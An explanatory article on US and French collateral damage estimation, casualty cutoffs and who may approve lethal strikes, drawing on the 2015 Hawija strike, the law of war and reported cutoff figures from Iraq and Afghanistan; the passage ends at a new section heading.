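# Collateral damage estimates and who may approve a lethal strike

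## The legal and command decisions behind a strike

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the unintended or incidental harm an attack will do to people and objects that are not lawful military targets. The US armed forces developed the most influential procedure for making one, collateral damage estimation (CDE), and NATO has approved it for its own combat operations, according to a group of military veterans writing in Just Security. Commanders use the estimate to reduce the harm, for instance by choosing a different weapon or angle of attack, and to help decide who may order the strike. When the forecast passes a set number of casualties, called the casualty cutoff, the decision moves to a more senior officer, and for some targets to a minister or a president.

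### A strike request, from nomination to decision

In May 2015 the US-led coalition fighting Islamic State was considering an attack on a group of warehouses in Hawija, a town in northern Iraq. Intelligence reports described the site as a car-bomb factory and weapons store. An American officer later reconstructed the decision in US Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015), which the US military has released with many passages blacked out.

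Intelligence agencies vetted the nomination first. The Pentagon's office for countering home-made bombs judged that the buildings suited car-bomb production, partly because vehicles could drive straight through them. The CIA, citing four human sources, agreed that the site probably belonged to Islamic State, but noted that a strike might cause collateral damage in the residential neighbourhood next to it.

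On 28 May a working group cleared the target for further development. At 3 p.m. on 29 May the coalition task force's intelligence staff presented it to a coordination board, which validated it. At 6 p.m. the task force commander approved the strike and put it on a fast track. On 31 May the deputy commander of the air component and the task force's deputy commander for air also signed off, and the latter set the attack for 2 June. On 1 June planners briefed a night strike on six aimpoints, including the aircraft and munitions to be used. Dutch F-16s carried out the strike.

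The released text shows who identified the target and who made the decision, but much less about the people in between. The coalition's air operations centre assembled the target file, but the passages on weapons and on the estimate are mostly redacted, and no lawyer is mentioned. A set of Joint Staff briefing slides, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), describes the usual process. Staff first check whether the intelligence supports nominating the target. An "effects and legal review" follows, before the coordination board lists the target. Targeting specialists then match a weapon to the target and estimate the collateral damage in the same stage, because changing the weapon changes the estimate. The file goes to a commander, who decides on the collateral damage, checks whether they have the authority to make that decision, and seeks higher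 approval if they don't.

Lawyers advise the commanders who decide on a strike, so a good deal depends on how freely the lawyers can speak. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

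At Hawija the bombs set off the explosives inside the factory, and that second blast wrecked a residential area about 500 feet to the north. US Central Command's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015) lists 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged, and notes press reports of 70 to 74 civilian deaths. *Committee Sorgdrager*, from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, puts the toll at 85 or more.

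The investigating officer nonetheless found the Hawija strike lawful and within the rules. The officer wrote that the estimation method does not account for secondary explosions because nobody can consistently predict them. Under the official instruction, commanders only have to stay aware of the risk. The officer also pointed to thirteen other attacks on bomb factories, none of which had set a precedent for such devastation. But some of the thirteen came after Hawija, which weakens the comparison because they cannot have shaped what anyone expected beforehand.

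Almost ten years after the attack, a Dutch committee led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager delivered its own report on it to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025). DutchNews reported in *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) that the committee found that the Netherlands had known of the risks and that the defence minister at the time had repeatedly misinformed parliament. Despite their difference in tone, the two inquiries are close on the first point, since the American officer also wrote that the people involved understood the danger of a secondary explosion from the target briefings. However, the method could not estimate how many casualties such an explosion would cause.

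### What the law requires

The rules on attacks appear most fully in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but the veterans in Just Security explain that its main targeting rules still bind American forces because they are also part of customary international law.

The basic rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would, in the circumstances at the time, offer a definite military advantage. A working car-bomb factory clearly meets this test. An ordinary house does not, though it can become a military objective if fighters use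 it as a firing position.

Precautions in attack come next. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- prefer, among targets offering a similar advantage, the one whose attack endangers civilians least;
- give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it;
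- call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The precautions required depend largely on what is "feasible." A second drone might spot a family near the target, but another unit may need that drone more, and warning a wanted man gives him time to leave.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so lawyers judge the attacker on what he knew or should have known beforehand. The eventual death toll matters only as evidence of whether the forecast was reasonable. At Hawija the commander expected the strike to "moderately degrade" Islamic State's production of car bombs for its fighting in the Tigris valley, and the investigating officer concluded that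 nobody had expected civilian casualties. That made proportionality easy to judge. The officer never had to weigh the same moderate gain against seventy expected deaths, which would have been a very different case.

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, incidental civilian harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive, a requirement known as proportionality. So an attack likely to kill one bystander breaks the law if the attacker could feasibly have waited an hour for the street to empty. Proportionality does not oblige a commander to use the smallest bomb that would destroy the target. A 2017 analysis in The Cipher Brief gives the example of the very large bomb that US forces had recently dropped on an Islamic State camp in eastern Afghanistan. Several smaller bombs might have destroyed the camp equally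 well, but the choice raised no question of proportionality because no civilians or protected buildings were within the blast radius.

The law sets no permitted number of civilian deaths. The US Defense Department says so explicitly in its Law of War Manual, and *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) excerpts the July 2023 edition for students. According to the Manual, proportionality often involves "difficult and subjective comparisons", and governments kept the word out of the treaties because it might suggest that a precise comparison is possible. An attack can also cause some incidental harm and still be proportionate. Ten expected civilian deaths might therefore be lawful in an attack on a headquarters directing an offensive, while two would be unlawful in an attack on a lone sentry. Because the comparison is so subjective, the veterans in Just Security think the rule on precautions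 protects civilians more in practice than proportionality does.

The 2023 edition of the Law of War Manual changed the department's position on doubt. The US Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced that the new edition explains more fully how to determine that a person or object is a lawful target. The new text includes a presumption of civilian status, which the Protocol had long contained. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, called the changes significant but confusing to implement.

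### Rules of engagement and other orders

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where, how and against whom a force may attack. They can be stricter than the law but never more permissive. Such orders can also take the form of a tactical directive. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, used one to restrict air strikes on residential compounds to a few prescribed conditions and to bar force against mosques except in self-defence. In March 2010 he prohibited night raids by coalition troops unless Afghan forces were present. He thought the raids were effective but limited them because of the anger they caused. Allies flying side by side may also work under different rules. The Joint Staff slides show that in Afghanistan in 2009, American aircraft followed American rules and all other aircraft followed other rules.

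One standard requirement is positive identification, which the slides define as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. Commanders can make the requirement more specific. If nobody can see the target, for example, the rules might require two kinds of evidence, such as a telephone intercept and earlier intelligence about a meeting in the building. The identification must also be continuous until the weapon strikes, so if a drone crew loses sight of the man it has been following, it must identify him again. The term originally covered only the target and not whether civilians were nearby, but in recent years US forces have expanded it to include a check for civilians.

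No-strike lists mark places that forces should leave alone. US regional commands keep one for each country in their area and, according to the slides, update it daily. One category holds embassies, religious sites, hospitals, schools, refugee camps and dams. A second holds housing, hotels, markets, utilities and any facility whose function is unknown. Sources differ on how firm the lists are. The veterans in Just Security write that forces may override them only in very narrow circumstances, such as defending troops under fire from a listed site. The Manual, as The Cipher Brief quotes it, describes lists of objects that need "additional review or higher-level approval" before an attack, which suggests an approval step rather than a near-total ban. A separate restricted target list names valid military targets that forces may hit only under stated conditions, for example at night or with guided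 weapons. The Hawija factory was not on the no-strike list, and planners had classified it as having no civilian use.

Staff can apply all this more thoroughly when they have more time. Hawija was a deliberate strike, which planners prepare in advance and take through a series of boards. Dynamic strikes hit targets that appear during operations, and a small team has to find, fix, track and engage the target in one sequence. When there is no time for a full estimate, pilots, drone operators or the controllers who direct aircraft from the ground can make a quick "field" version. On 13 March 2015 coalition aircraft made a dynamic strike on an Islamic State checkpoint near Al Hatra, also in Iraq. The US military's *Executive Summary of Allegations of Civilian Casualties (CIVCAS)* concluded that the attack had probably killed four civilians. The air operations centre heard of the possible deaths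 from an Iraqi woman whose car the strike had destroyed. The veterans in Just Security believe that civilians face the greatest danger when there is the least time to deliberate. That is plausible as a general rule, but the Hawija strike went through every board and killed many times more people than the one at Al Hatra.

### Legality, policy and authority

Whether a strike is lawful, whether policy allows it and who may approve it are separate questions. The Hawija investigator was ordered to address each separately, and found that the attack complied with the law of war, that it broke no rule of engagement or command policy, and that the task force commander had authorised it. Public argument tends to treat the three questions as one, and the armed forces sometimes do too. In the Joint Staff slides, the last of five basic questions combines, in one sentence, whether the harm would be excessive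 and "do I need to elevate this decision to the next level of command".

A casualty cutoff determines only who may approve a strike. The veterans in Just Security give the example of a strike with an estimate of two civilian deaths. If two is not excessive for that target, the strike is lawful, but the rules of engagement may still require approval from a one-star general instead of the lower-ranking team that handles most targets. A strike below the cutoff can still be unlawful if the target has very little military value or an easy precaution was available. Policy can also restrict which strikes are allowed, regardless of who approves them. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities would kill or injure no civilians.

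On 17 March 2017, an air strike in Mosul killed many civilians, around 200 by some reports. Three months earlier, US Central Command had amended the rules of engagement so that the coalition commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, could delegate approval of certain strikes to his subordinates, and he had done so. Many people asked whether the coalition had loosened its protection of civilians. According to the analysis in The Cipher Brief, only the approval authority had moved, while the law was the same and the change did not reflect a greater willingness to accept casualties.

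That seems right as a matter of law, but it is less reassuring about what will happen in practice. The Manual explains that senior commanders probably understand the wider military context better and have more resources for extra precautions. If so, handing the decision to a junior officer can change which strikes go ahead even if the law stays the same, because proportionality is a judgement and a different person is now making it. The Cipher Brief's analysis accepts that something is lost, but defends the trade-off as rational for an army on the offensive that needs faster decisions.

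The Hawija investigator, an officer for US Army Central, may have wanted to move authority over strikes on bomb factories to a higher level. The officer's final recommendations said that forces should assume any attack on a bomb factory will cause some secondary explosions. The next passage is redacted, but its footnote is still visible. It cites the instruction for sensitive target review, the process that sends certain targets to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

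## How planners estimate civilian casualties

The Hawija investigator could point to a gap in the estimation method because the method follows fixed, written steps. The steps come from an instruction that the heads of the US armed services reissue every few years. The military has made public the December 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), or CJCSI 3160.01B. Analysts now work from a later edition. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites 3160.01E, of 31 July 2024, so details may have changed. The overall structure seems to remain, since the school still teaches five levels of analysis under almost the same names.

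In the 2015 edition, the method starts from five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings, human shields or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian and other noncombatant casualties will the attack probably cause?
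5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a more senior person to decide?

Analysts answer the first two questions at level 1 and the third at levels 2 to 4. At level 5 they estimate casualties, which answers the fourth question and helps determine who may approve the strike. The commander still judges whether the harm would be excessive.

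For the first question, estimation analysts only confirm that somebody else has identified the target, and they stop if nobody has. If that identification is wrong, an analyst can do every later step correctly for a house that has the wrong people in it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note, in a footnote to this question, that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

### The hazard radius

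At levels 1 to 4, an analyst draws a line around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. The distance from the target to the line is the collateral effects radius. It combines the reach of the warhead's most dangerous effect with an allowance for the weapon landing in the wrong place.

That allowance covers two kinds of error. Delivery error is the radius of a circle around the aimpoint in which 90% of the weapons should land. Target location error is the distance within which the target's true position lies 90% of the time. Weapons specialists combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

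total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

In an invented example, a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres give a total error of 10 metres. Even when everything works as designed, about one weapon in ten is expected to land outside the allowance.

An inter-service group of munitions experts publishes the radii in tables, which it updates every year and keeps on a classified network. The group draws on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. It rounds the radii up, and for guided weapons it usually assumes the least accurate guidance system available for the warhead. But it also assumes rolling terrain and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the true radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground.

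Analysts mark out the collateral hazard area by measuring the radius outward from the edge of the target or from the exact aimpoint. If no civilian object lies inside the area, the result is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. If one does, the result is "high", which at the first four levels means only that the analyst must go on to the next level. The next level usually has a smaller radius and stricter conditions on the weapon.

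For levels 1 to 3, the experts set the radius so that a person outside it has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound, meaning one that needs treatment at a medical facility. They assume the person is standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. At level 4, the test is blast damage to buildings. The instruction gives the limit as less than 1% structural damage in one place and less than a 1% probability of damage in another, and it doesn't reconcile these different limits.

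A risk just under 10% per person can still mean several casualties when many people are exposed. If thirty people stood just outside the line and each had a 9% chance of a serious wound, the expected number of seriously wounded would be 2.7, but the result would still be "low" and the commander would receive no casualty figure. The real risk at the line should usually be lower because the experts round the radii up and allow for error. Still, the flat "no" for casualties at levels 1 to 4 in the Joint Staff slides from 2009 is too strong.

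### Levels 1 to 4

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 the most important and complex step. Analysts first confirm the target's identity, outline it on an image and check that it is a valid military target under the rules of engagement. They then apply a single radius, large enough to cover almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory, and look for anything civilian inside it. They may ignore a building only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house without a roof. If they can't get imagery less than 90 days old, they must tell the commander about the added risk. If they find nothing of concern, the commander may use nearly any conventional weapon in any way.

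Some targets go to level 5 regardless of their distance from neighbouring sites. These include dual-use targets, such as a power station that supplies both an army and a town. Analysts count everyone inside a dual-use target as a civilian unless they have more specific intelligence. They also count people whom the enemy is using as shields without their consent or knowledge, and shields whose status nobody can determine. If the target is a chemical plant or a refinery, another agency models the toxic cloud, and the analysts add that agency's casualty figure to their own. If the hazardous site is only near the target, they first try to find a weapon that would leave the site intact.

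Level 2 limits the attack to precision-guided weapons. The analyst doesn't have to choose a warhead yet. Instead, the analyst uses one radius for all guided weapons with a single warhead and another for guided cluster weapons, each based on the largest weapon of its kind. A "low" result therefore lets the commander pick almost any guided weapon in the class.

At level 3 the analyst has to name the warhead. Unguided bombs and artillery also enter the calculation at this level, each with its own table. The fuze starts to matter too, because a bomb that explodes on the surface throws fragments a long way. With a delay fuze, the bomb explodes after burying itself or entering a solid building, so the earth or walls absorb most of the fragments. The main danger to people outside is then the earth and rubble thrown up by the explosion, for which the tables give a separate radius. If the result is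 "low", the pilot must use that warhead or one with a smaller radius, and must also use the delay fuze if the analyst relied on it.

Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors. The reasoning is that nobody can predict how many people will be passing by, so planners can protect only what they can see or know about. Analysts classify the neighbouring buildings by how well they resist blast, and each type has its own radius. If they can't tell what a building is made of, they use an average value. Where construction varies, they may be more cautious and apply the radius for the weakest building instead of the nearest one. At this level, bombs must have a delay fuze, with few exceptions. The instruction also excludes cluster weapons and strongly discourages unguided bombs and artillery.

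If a known outdoor place such as a market or a cemetery lies inside the level 3 area, planners can no longer assume that people are indoors, and the target ends up at level 5. For people indoors, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that blunt injuries from collapsing buildings and debris cause most of the harm. But they concede that nobody has characterised the effects of blast debris, although forces in the field have seen that it is a significant danger. The 1% limit on structural damage therefore measures injury only indirectly, and the relationship between damage and injury is partly unknown.

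Analysts have five techniques for reducing harm. Besides delay fuzes, they can recommend a direction of attack, because tests show that most lethal effects occur in front of the warhead. They can move the aimpoint away from a neighbouring building. They can also take account of walls, other buildings or vegetation that would shield civilians. Finally, they can have the weapon detonate in the air, which reduces blast damage to buildings but makes the fragments more dangerous to anyone outside. The instruction recommends air bursts for artillery at level 4, on the assumption that people have already taken cover.

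These restrictions carry risks for the attacker. A buried bomb may not destroy the target, and the attack direction that is safest for civilians may take an aircraft over air defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as a way to balance danger to civilians against danger to the mission and friendly forces. If a pilot can't follow the recommended heading, the rules of engagement and command policy determine whether the pilot should ignore it, change the weapon or abort.

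Analysts take moving targets through the same levels, but use the distance at the moment of impact. They can draw the radius around the buildings along a vehicle's likely route instead of around the vehicle. A strike is "low" if the vehicle will be outside all those circles when the weapon arrives. Since the vehicle keeps moving after the weapon leaves the aircraft, the analyst has to leave a margin for its speed and the weapon's time of flight.

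### Level 5 and the casualty formula

At level 5 the analyst has usually run out of ways to keep civilians outside the line and has to estimate how many the attack will kill or injure. For each affected building or outdoor place, the calculation is:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

To find the affected area, the analyst multiplies the building's length, width and number of floors to get its total floor area, then estimates, to the nearest 5%, the share of that area within the hazard radius. A table for the region gives the number of people per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor, which is either 1.0 or 0.25, is the share of people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties.

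For outdoor places, the factor is 1.0. For buildings, the analyst divides the hazard area into an inner and an outer ring at half the radius. If any part of a building lies in the inner ring, the factor is 1.0 for the building's whole affected area. If the building touches only the outer ring, the factor is 0.25. The analyst doesn't count buildings that are shielded from the weapon by something else.

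The analyst totals the estimated casualties separately for day, for night and for "episodic" events such as a religious service or a football match. The totals include any human shields and any casualties from toxic clouds or floods. The analyst then rounds each total up to the next whole number and compares it with the casualty cutoff in the rules of engagement.

Suppose a strike would affect two residential buildings in a region with a hypothetical density of 4 people per 1,000 square feet by night and 2 by day. Building A has 7,200 square feet of floor space. Half of it is within the radius, and one corner reaches the inner ring. Building B has 1,000 affected square feet, all in the outer ring.

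| | Affected area (sq ft) | Casualty factor | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building A | 3,600 | 1.0 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Building B | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| Casualty estimate (rounded up) | | | 16 | 8 |

With a cutoff of 10, only the night estimate is too high, so the analyst reports the target as level 5 "low" with the restriction "Day attack only". An estimate of exactly 10 would also count as "low", because only a total above the cutoff is "high".

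If the densities in the table were twice as large, but the buildings, the bomb and the people inside were the same, the sums would be 30.8 and 15.4, and the estimates 31 and 16. Both estimates exceed the cutoff, so the result would be "high", and the decision would normally go to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated it.

The casualty factor can make just as much difference. If planners moved the aimpoint a few yards so that building A lay entirely in the outer ring, its factor would fall to 0.25. Even with half the building still affected, the night estimate would fall from 16 to 5 and a night attack would become possible. Some of that drop is real, because people further from an explosion are safer, but the danger can't fall by three-quarters at a single line. A planner who wants a "low" result could get one by shifting the aimpoint slightly, though a careful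 planner should also move the bomb away from a house.

Changes to the instruction can also affect the result. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), required analysts to include the entire building for a dual-use target if intelligence staff had not specifically counted the people in it. Under the 2015 rule, analysts included only the part within the hazard radius. If building A were a dual-use target, the 2009 rule would count all 7,200 square feet, and the estimates for the two buildings would be 30 by night and 15 by day. Both are above the cutoff, so the daytime strike that passes under the 2015 rule would have been "high" in 2009.

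At the earlier levels, "low" means that no known civilian object is inside the hazard area, but at level 5 it means that the estimate does not exceed the cutoff. The "low" strike in the example has an estimate of eight casualties, and it would be "high" in an operation with a cutoff of five. The timing restrictions also depend on the cutoff. If the day and night estimates are both above it but the estimate for an episodic event is not, one of the standard phrases allows an attack only during that event. This might apply if a weekly market in the next village emptied the houses around the target.

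### Where the population figures come from

The density table in the released instruction has rows for about two dozen kinds of place, including slum housing, schools, restaurants, foundries and stadiums. The columns for day, night and episodic events are blank. Each US regional command is responsible for its own area's tables and may use several for one country. The commands send their requests to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee.

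The laboratory's task is difficult because people in different places use the same kind of building differently. *What the People are Within, the Buildings Express Without*, a paper on the project, calls this variation the greatest challenge and acknowledges that researchers' own cultural perceptions and biases guide their estimates. The environment and local culture also affect how many people are inside and when. A peacetime table could be badly wrong in a war. If displaced relatives move in with a family, the number of people in the house may easily double, the same change that moved the example from "low" to "high".

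Commands can replace the table's figures with better information. Drone crews may watch a building for days to learn who comes and goes, which the military calls its pattern of life, or a commander on the ground may know that a school has closed. Under the 2015 instruction, a refined figure remains valid only while forces maintain observation and identification of the target, so the best estimates depend on surveillance that is often scarce. Without it, analysts use default assumptions, such as treating a tent as a poor rural family home.

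### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list the method's exclusions openly. The most important for civilians are:

- **Unpredictable passers-by.** The estimate leaves out people walking down the street and cars on the road unless planners have precise information about them. Predictable crowds, such as rush-hour traffic or a parade, should be included at level 5.
- **Secondary explosions.** The estimate does not cover the explosion of ammunition or fuel at the target.
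- **Malfunctions and unexpected errors.** The method assumes that weapons and their guidance systems work as designed and that crews do not change their tactics.
- **Some direct-fire weapons.** Forces do not need an estimate for tank guns, machine guns, or aircraft guns and rockets up to 105 mm. The reasoning is that the danger comes from where the rounds land and less from the explosive in each one. The law of war still applies to them.

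The method also doesn't cover nuclear or cyber weapons, or the first rounds that artillery crews fire to correct their aim.

Hawija was a case of the second exclusion, secondary explosions, and Al Hatra, where the strike destroyed a civilian's car, probably fell under the first, transient civilians. The Joint Chiefs issued the 2015 edition six months after Hawija and still left out secondary explosions. According to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Activities of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2025), the centre's staff joined a working group on collateral damage in late 2024 and began to address gaps in the method, such as secondary detonations and transient civilians.

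The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the output as a "conservative" picture of the risk. That is fair for much of the calculation, in which experts round up and often assume the worst case. But the method excludes some risks, such as a warehouse full of explosives beside a residential district, and rounding up the radius of a bomb does not account for them. These exclusions would all tend to make the estimate too low, though how far estimates differ from real outcomes is an empirical question.

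Under the instruction, nobody may present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", and neither analysts nor commanders should treat the values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". Analysts must tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any techniques they used to reduce the harm. These warnings are sound but probably hard to follow, because the report records the estimate as a whole number and the rules of engagement compare it with a whole-number cutoff. A commander with an estimate of 8 and a cutoff of 10 gets a clear answer, even if the real range might be zero to thirty.

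### Field estimates and the people who make them

Certified analysts normally make the formal estimate in an operations centre. The quicker field version uses the same concepts and tables but is usually a spoken judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it a "degraded mode" that can increase risk.

As safeguards, regional commanders decide who may make field estimates, someone in the approval chain should be a certified analyst, and the estimator should keep a record for later review. Level 4 is normally not allowed in the field, which makes sense because a pilot under pressure can't be expected to classify the walls of nearby houses. That leaves field estimators with the wider radii and simpler choices of the first three levels.

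Under the instruction, the estimate should also not be the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target, and it does not limit the right of self-defence. Troops under fire can call for an air strike without waiting for a casualty estimate, though they may use only the force needed to respond decisively to the threat.

The Joint Targeting School qualifies formal analysts in five days, or about 40 hours including preparation. Students spend 18.5 hours in lectures and 12 on practical exercises, then take a 90-minute practical exam and a one-hour written exam. They must score at least 80% on both, and anyone who fails either exam must repeat the whole course. The course introduces the software that automates the method after the exams, and students do not have to know it to qualify.

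The five-day course is only the first stage of an analyst's preparation. Under the 2015 instruction, graduates could not make operational estimates until their own unit had certified them. They had to show that they could use the unit's tools and make accurate estimates under supervision, and analysts supporting a regional command also had to learn its rules of engagement. Anyone who had not made an estimate for twelve months had to be certified again. The method is deliberately simple so that different analysts get the same result. The harder judgements, such as what a building is for and how many people sleep there, depend on intelligence staff with other training.

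In 2009 only one school was accredited to teach the course. The 2026 syllabus lists eleven, including schools run by NATO, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and France.

### The French version

The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE) published its own doctrine, *Collateral Damage Estimation*, in 2014. It uses the same five levels and vocabulary, and the centre describes it as fully interoperable with the American and NATO method. It also has some of the same limits. French analysts can't account for civilians who appear unexpectedly, and the centre says the estimate informs the decision but does not itself authorise or forbid a strike.

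French forces may not use cluster weapons, which the American tables still included at levels 2 and 3 in 2015. French doctrine also kept target size as a criterion at level 2, while the Americans dropped their own size test in 2015.

The more important difference is that the American instruction fixes the thresholds for acceptable risk to civilians as part of its method, while in France the Defence Staff in Paris sets the acceptable probability of death or injury for each theatre of operations. CICDE gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% as examples. This risk stays constant from level 1 to level 4 because the restrictions on the weapon tighten as civilians get closer. At level 5 the risk is no longer constant, and the person who approves the strike has to understand that the strike will cause collateral damage.

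French doctrine also assigns each of the five levels to a more senior decision-maker than the last. If the Defence Staff chose a stricter risk figure, such as 0.1% instead of 10%, the safe distances would grow, more strikes would fail the early levels, and more of them would go to senior commanders, even if the targets and the number of civilians around them stayed the same.

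## How the estimate sets the level of approval

French doctrine moves the decision to a more senior person at each of the five levels. The American instruction of 2015 has one main step up in authority, at the end of level 5. An estimate at or below the casualty cutoff makes the target "5 Low", and the commander who normally handles such strikes can approve it. An estimate above the cutoff makes it "5 High", and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless orders have delegated it. *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a BuzzFeed News article, quotes a former senior military lawyer who described the cutoff as "a way of deciding who can approve the attack".

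### Low, high and sensitive

The President and the Secretary of Defense normally set the cutoff through the rules of engagement for an operation. If they don't, the regional commander may set one. According to Just Security, the rules for each theatre derive from the Standing Rules of Engagement, a general document signed by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and last updated in 2005. A president can therefore raise the cutoff from 5 to 10 without changing the law or the estimation method. Because the figure is usually classified, the public may not find out for years. Special operations forces and ordinary coalition aircraft can work under different cutoffs in the same country.

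Every 5 High target counts as sensitive and goes through sensitive target review. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a sensitive target as one where the planned action warrants review and approval by the Secretary of Defense or the President. A target can also be sensitive for reasons that have little to do with the casualty estimate, so a strike that planners expect to hurt nobody may still need the President's approval. Regional commanders must label a target sensitive when they expect the damage, the political consequences or other serious effects to exceed thresholds in the rules of engagement. A strike close to a border is sensitive if planners can't keep the weapon's effects out of the neighbouring country. A target that might release a toxic cloud or cause a flood can go up for review even if the estimate is low, because of the environmental damage or the risk of widening the war.

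A strike that planners expect to hurt many people may also need no approval beyond the usual commander's. The Joint Chiefs warn that commanders take on "significant risk of collateral damage" whenever they attack a level 5 target, and the warning applies to both "low" and "high" targets. The 5 Low label covers a bomb that would unavoidably damage a civilian power line but threaten nothing else. It also covers a bomb with an estimate of 30 casualties if the cutoff is 30.

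With a cutoff of zero, nearly every strike for which the analyst has counted anyone inside the hazard area needs higher approval, because analysts round every total up. Suppose the only building at risk has 1,000 affected square feet in the outer ring and 2 people per 1,000 square feet. The formula gives half a casualty, the analyst rounds it up to one, and the strike is "high".

The casualty cutoff covers only the people whom the method counts. A strike rated "low" at level 3 or 4 never gets a casualty estimate, so there is nothing to compare with the cutoff. At Hawija, the investigating officer found that nobody had expected civilian casualties, so even a cutoff of zero would not have sent the decision to a higher authority.

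### Mullah Omar and the first cutoffs

On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, an armed CIA drone found Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, then an Air Force major who led the cell running the drone operations, later described to Defense Daily what happened next. Omar walked out of his house and got into his car with four people around him. Lieutenant General Chuck Wald, who commanded the air forces, wanted to fire. A lawyer at US Central Command's headquarters in Florida told him the four were civilians and he could not shoot. Gersten objected that they were bodyguards and that his team had been watching for three days, but he was told he couldn't prove it. Omar drove away and the drone lost him. American forces hunted him for years, and Afghan officials announced in 2015 that he had died of tuberculosis in 2013.

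Several months after the missed strike, Central Command held a conference to agree on cutoffs in advance. According to Gersten, the numbers were mainly for use against people who questioned the commander's authority, "primarily the lawyers and other second guessers". If Wald's cutoff that day had been six and he had seen four people near the target, he could have fired and the lawyer would have had to stand down.

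On this account, the officers who devised the first cutoffs wanted to make strikes easier to approve. This is surprising, because many people now regard the cutoffs as a protection for civilians. But the account is Gersten's recollection alone, and he clearly thinks the lawyer was wrong. A cutoff would have let Wald fire without settling the disagreement Gersten describes, which was about who the four people were.

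Gersten also gives a more general explanation, which seems plausible. Before 2001, he says, the regional commander largely judged proportionality, and sometimes the pilot or tank crew did. Drones gave everyone more time and let lawyers and senior officials watch a strike live from thousands of miles away. They then wanted a say in it, and agreeing on a number beforehand was a way to limit the argument.

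### Cutoffs in Iraq and Afghanistan

For the invasion of Iraq in 2003 the cutoff was 30. This is one of the better-supported figures, since Defense Daily reported it from its own research and BuzzFeed News attributed it to documents released by WikiLeaks. The evidence for the following years is weaker. A recently retired officer told Military Times anonymously that the cutoff for some targets was as high as 26 during the American troop surge in Iraq that began in 2007. BuzzFeed News reported a cutoff of 6 after 2010.

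For the 2010 surge in Afghanistan, the same retired officer put the cutoff at 9, while BuzzFeed News reported that it was as low as 1. Both could be right if the cutoff varied between targets or units, as it did elsewhere, and both are far below the 30 of 2003. The officer said the number depended on the value of the target and on how sensitive local people were to foreign troops. That fits with General McChrystal's decision to restrict night raids in the same period out of concern about Afghan anger.

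The value of the target could matter more than the country. Gersten recalled that the cutoff was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

The estimate counts injured people as well as dead ones, and a more senior person could approve a strike above the cutoff. Journalists often omit both points when they describe the cutoff as the number of civilians whom forces may kill.

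According to Defense Daily, the cutoff for most targets was zero during much of the Obama administration. This can't be true of every theatre if the Afghan figures are roughly correct. The zero cutoff is best documented for the first year of the war against Islamic State. The military's declassified report on the March 2015 strike at Al Hatra contains "NCV = 0", which is rare official evidence of a cutoff in a current war. The strike probably killed four civilians, and BuzzFeed News wrote that it had violated the cutoff. But the cutoff applies to the estimate made before a strike, so the deaths would show a violation only if someone had forecast civilian casualties and approved the strike without referring it to a higher authority.

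### Delegation against Islamic State

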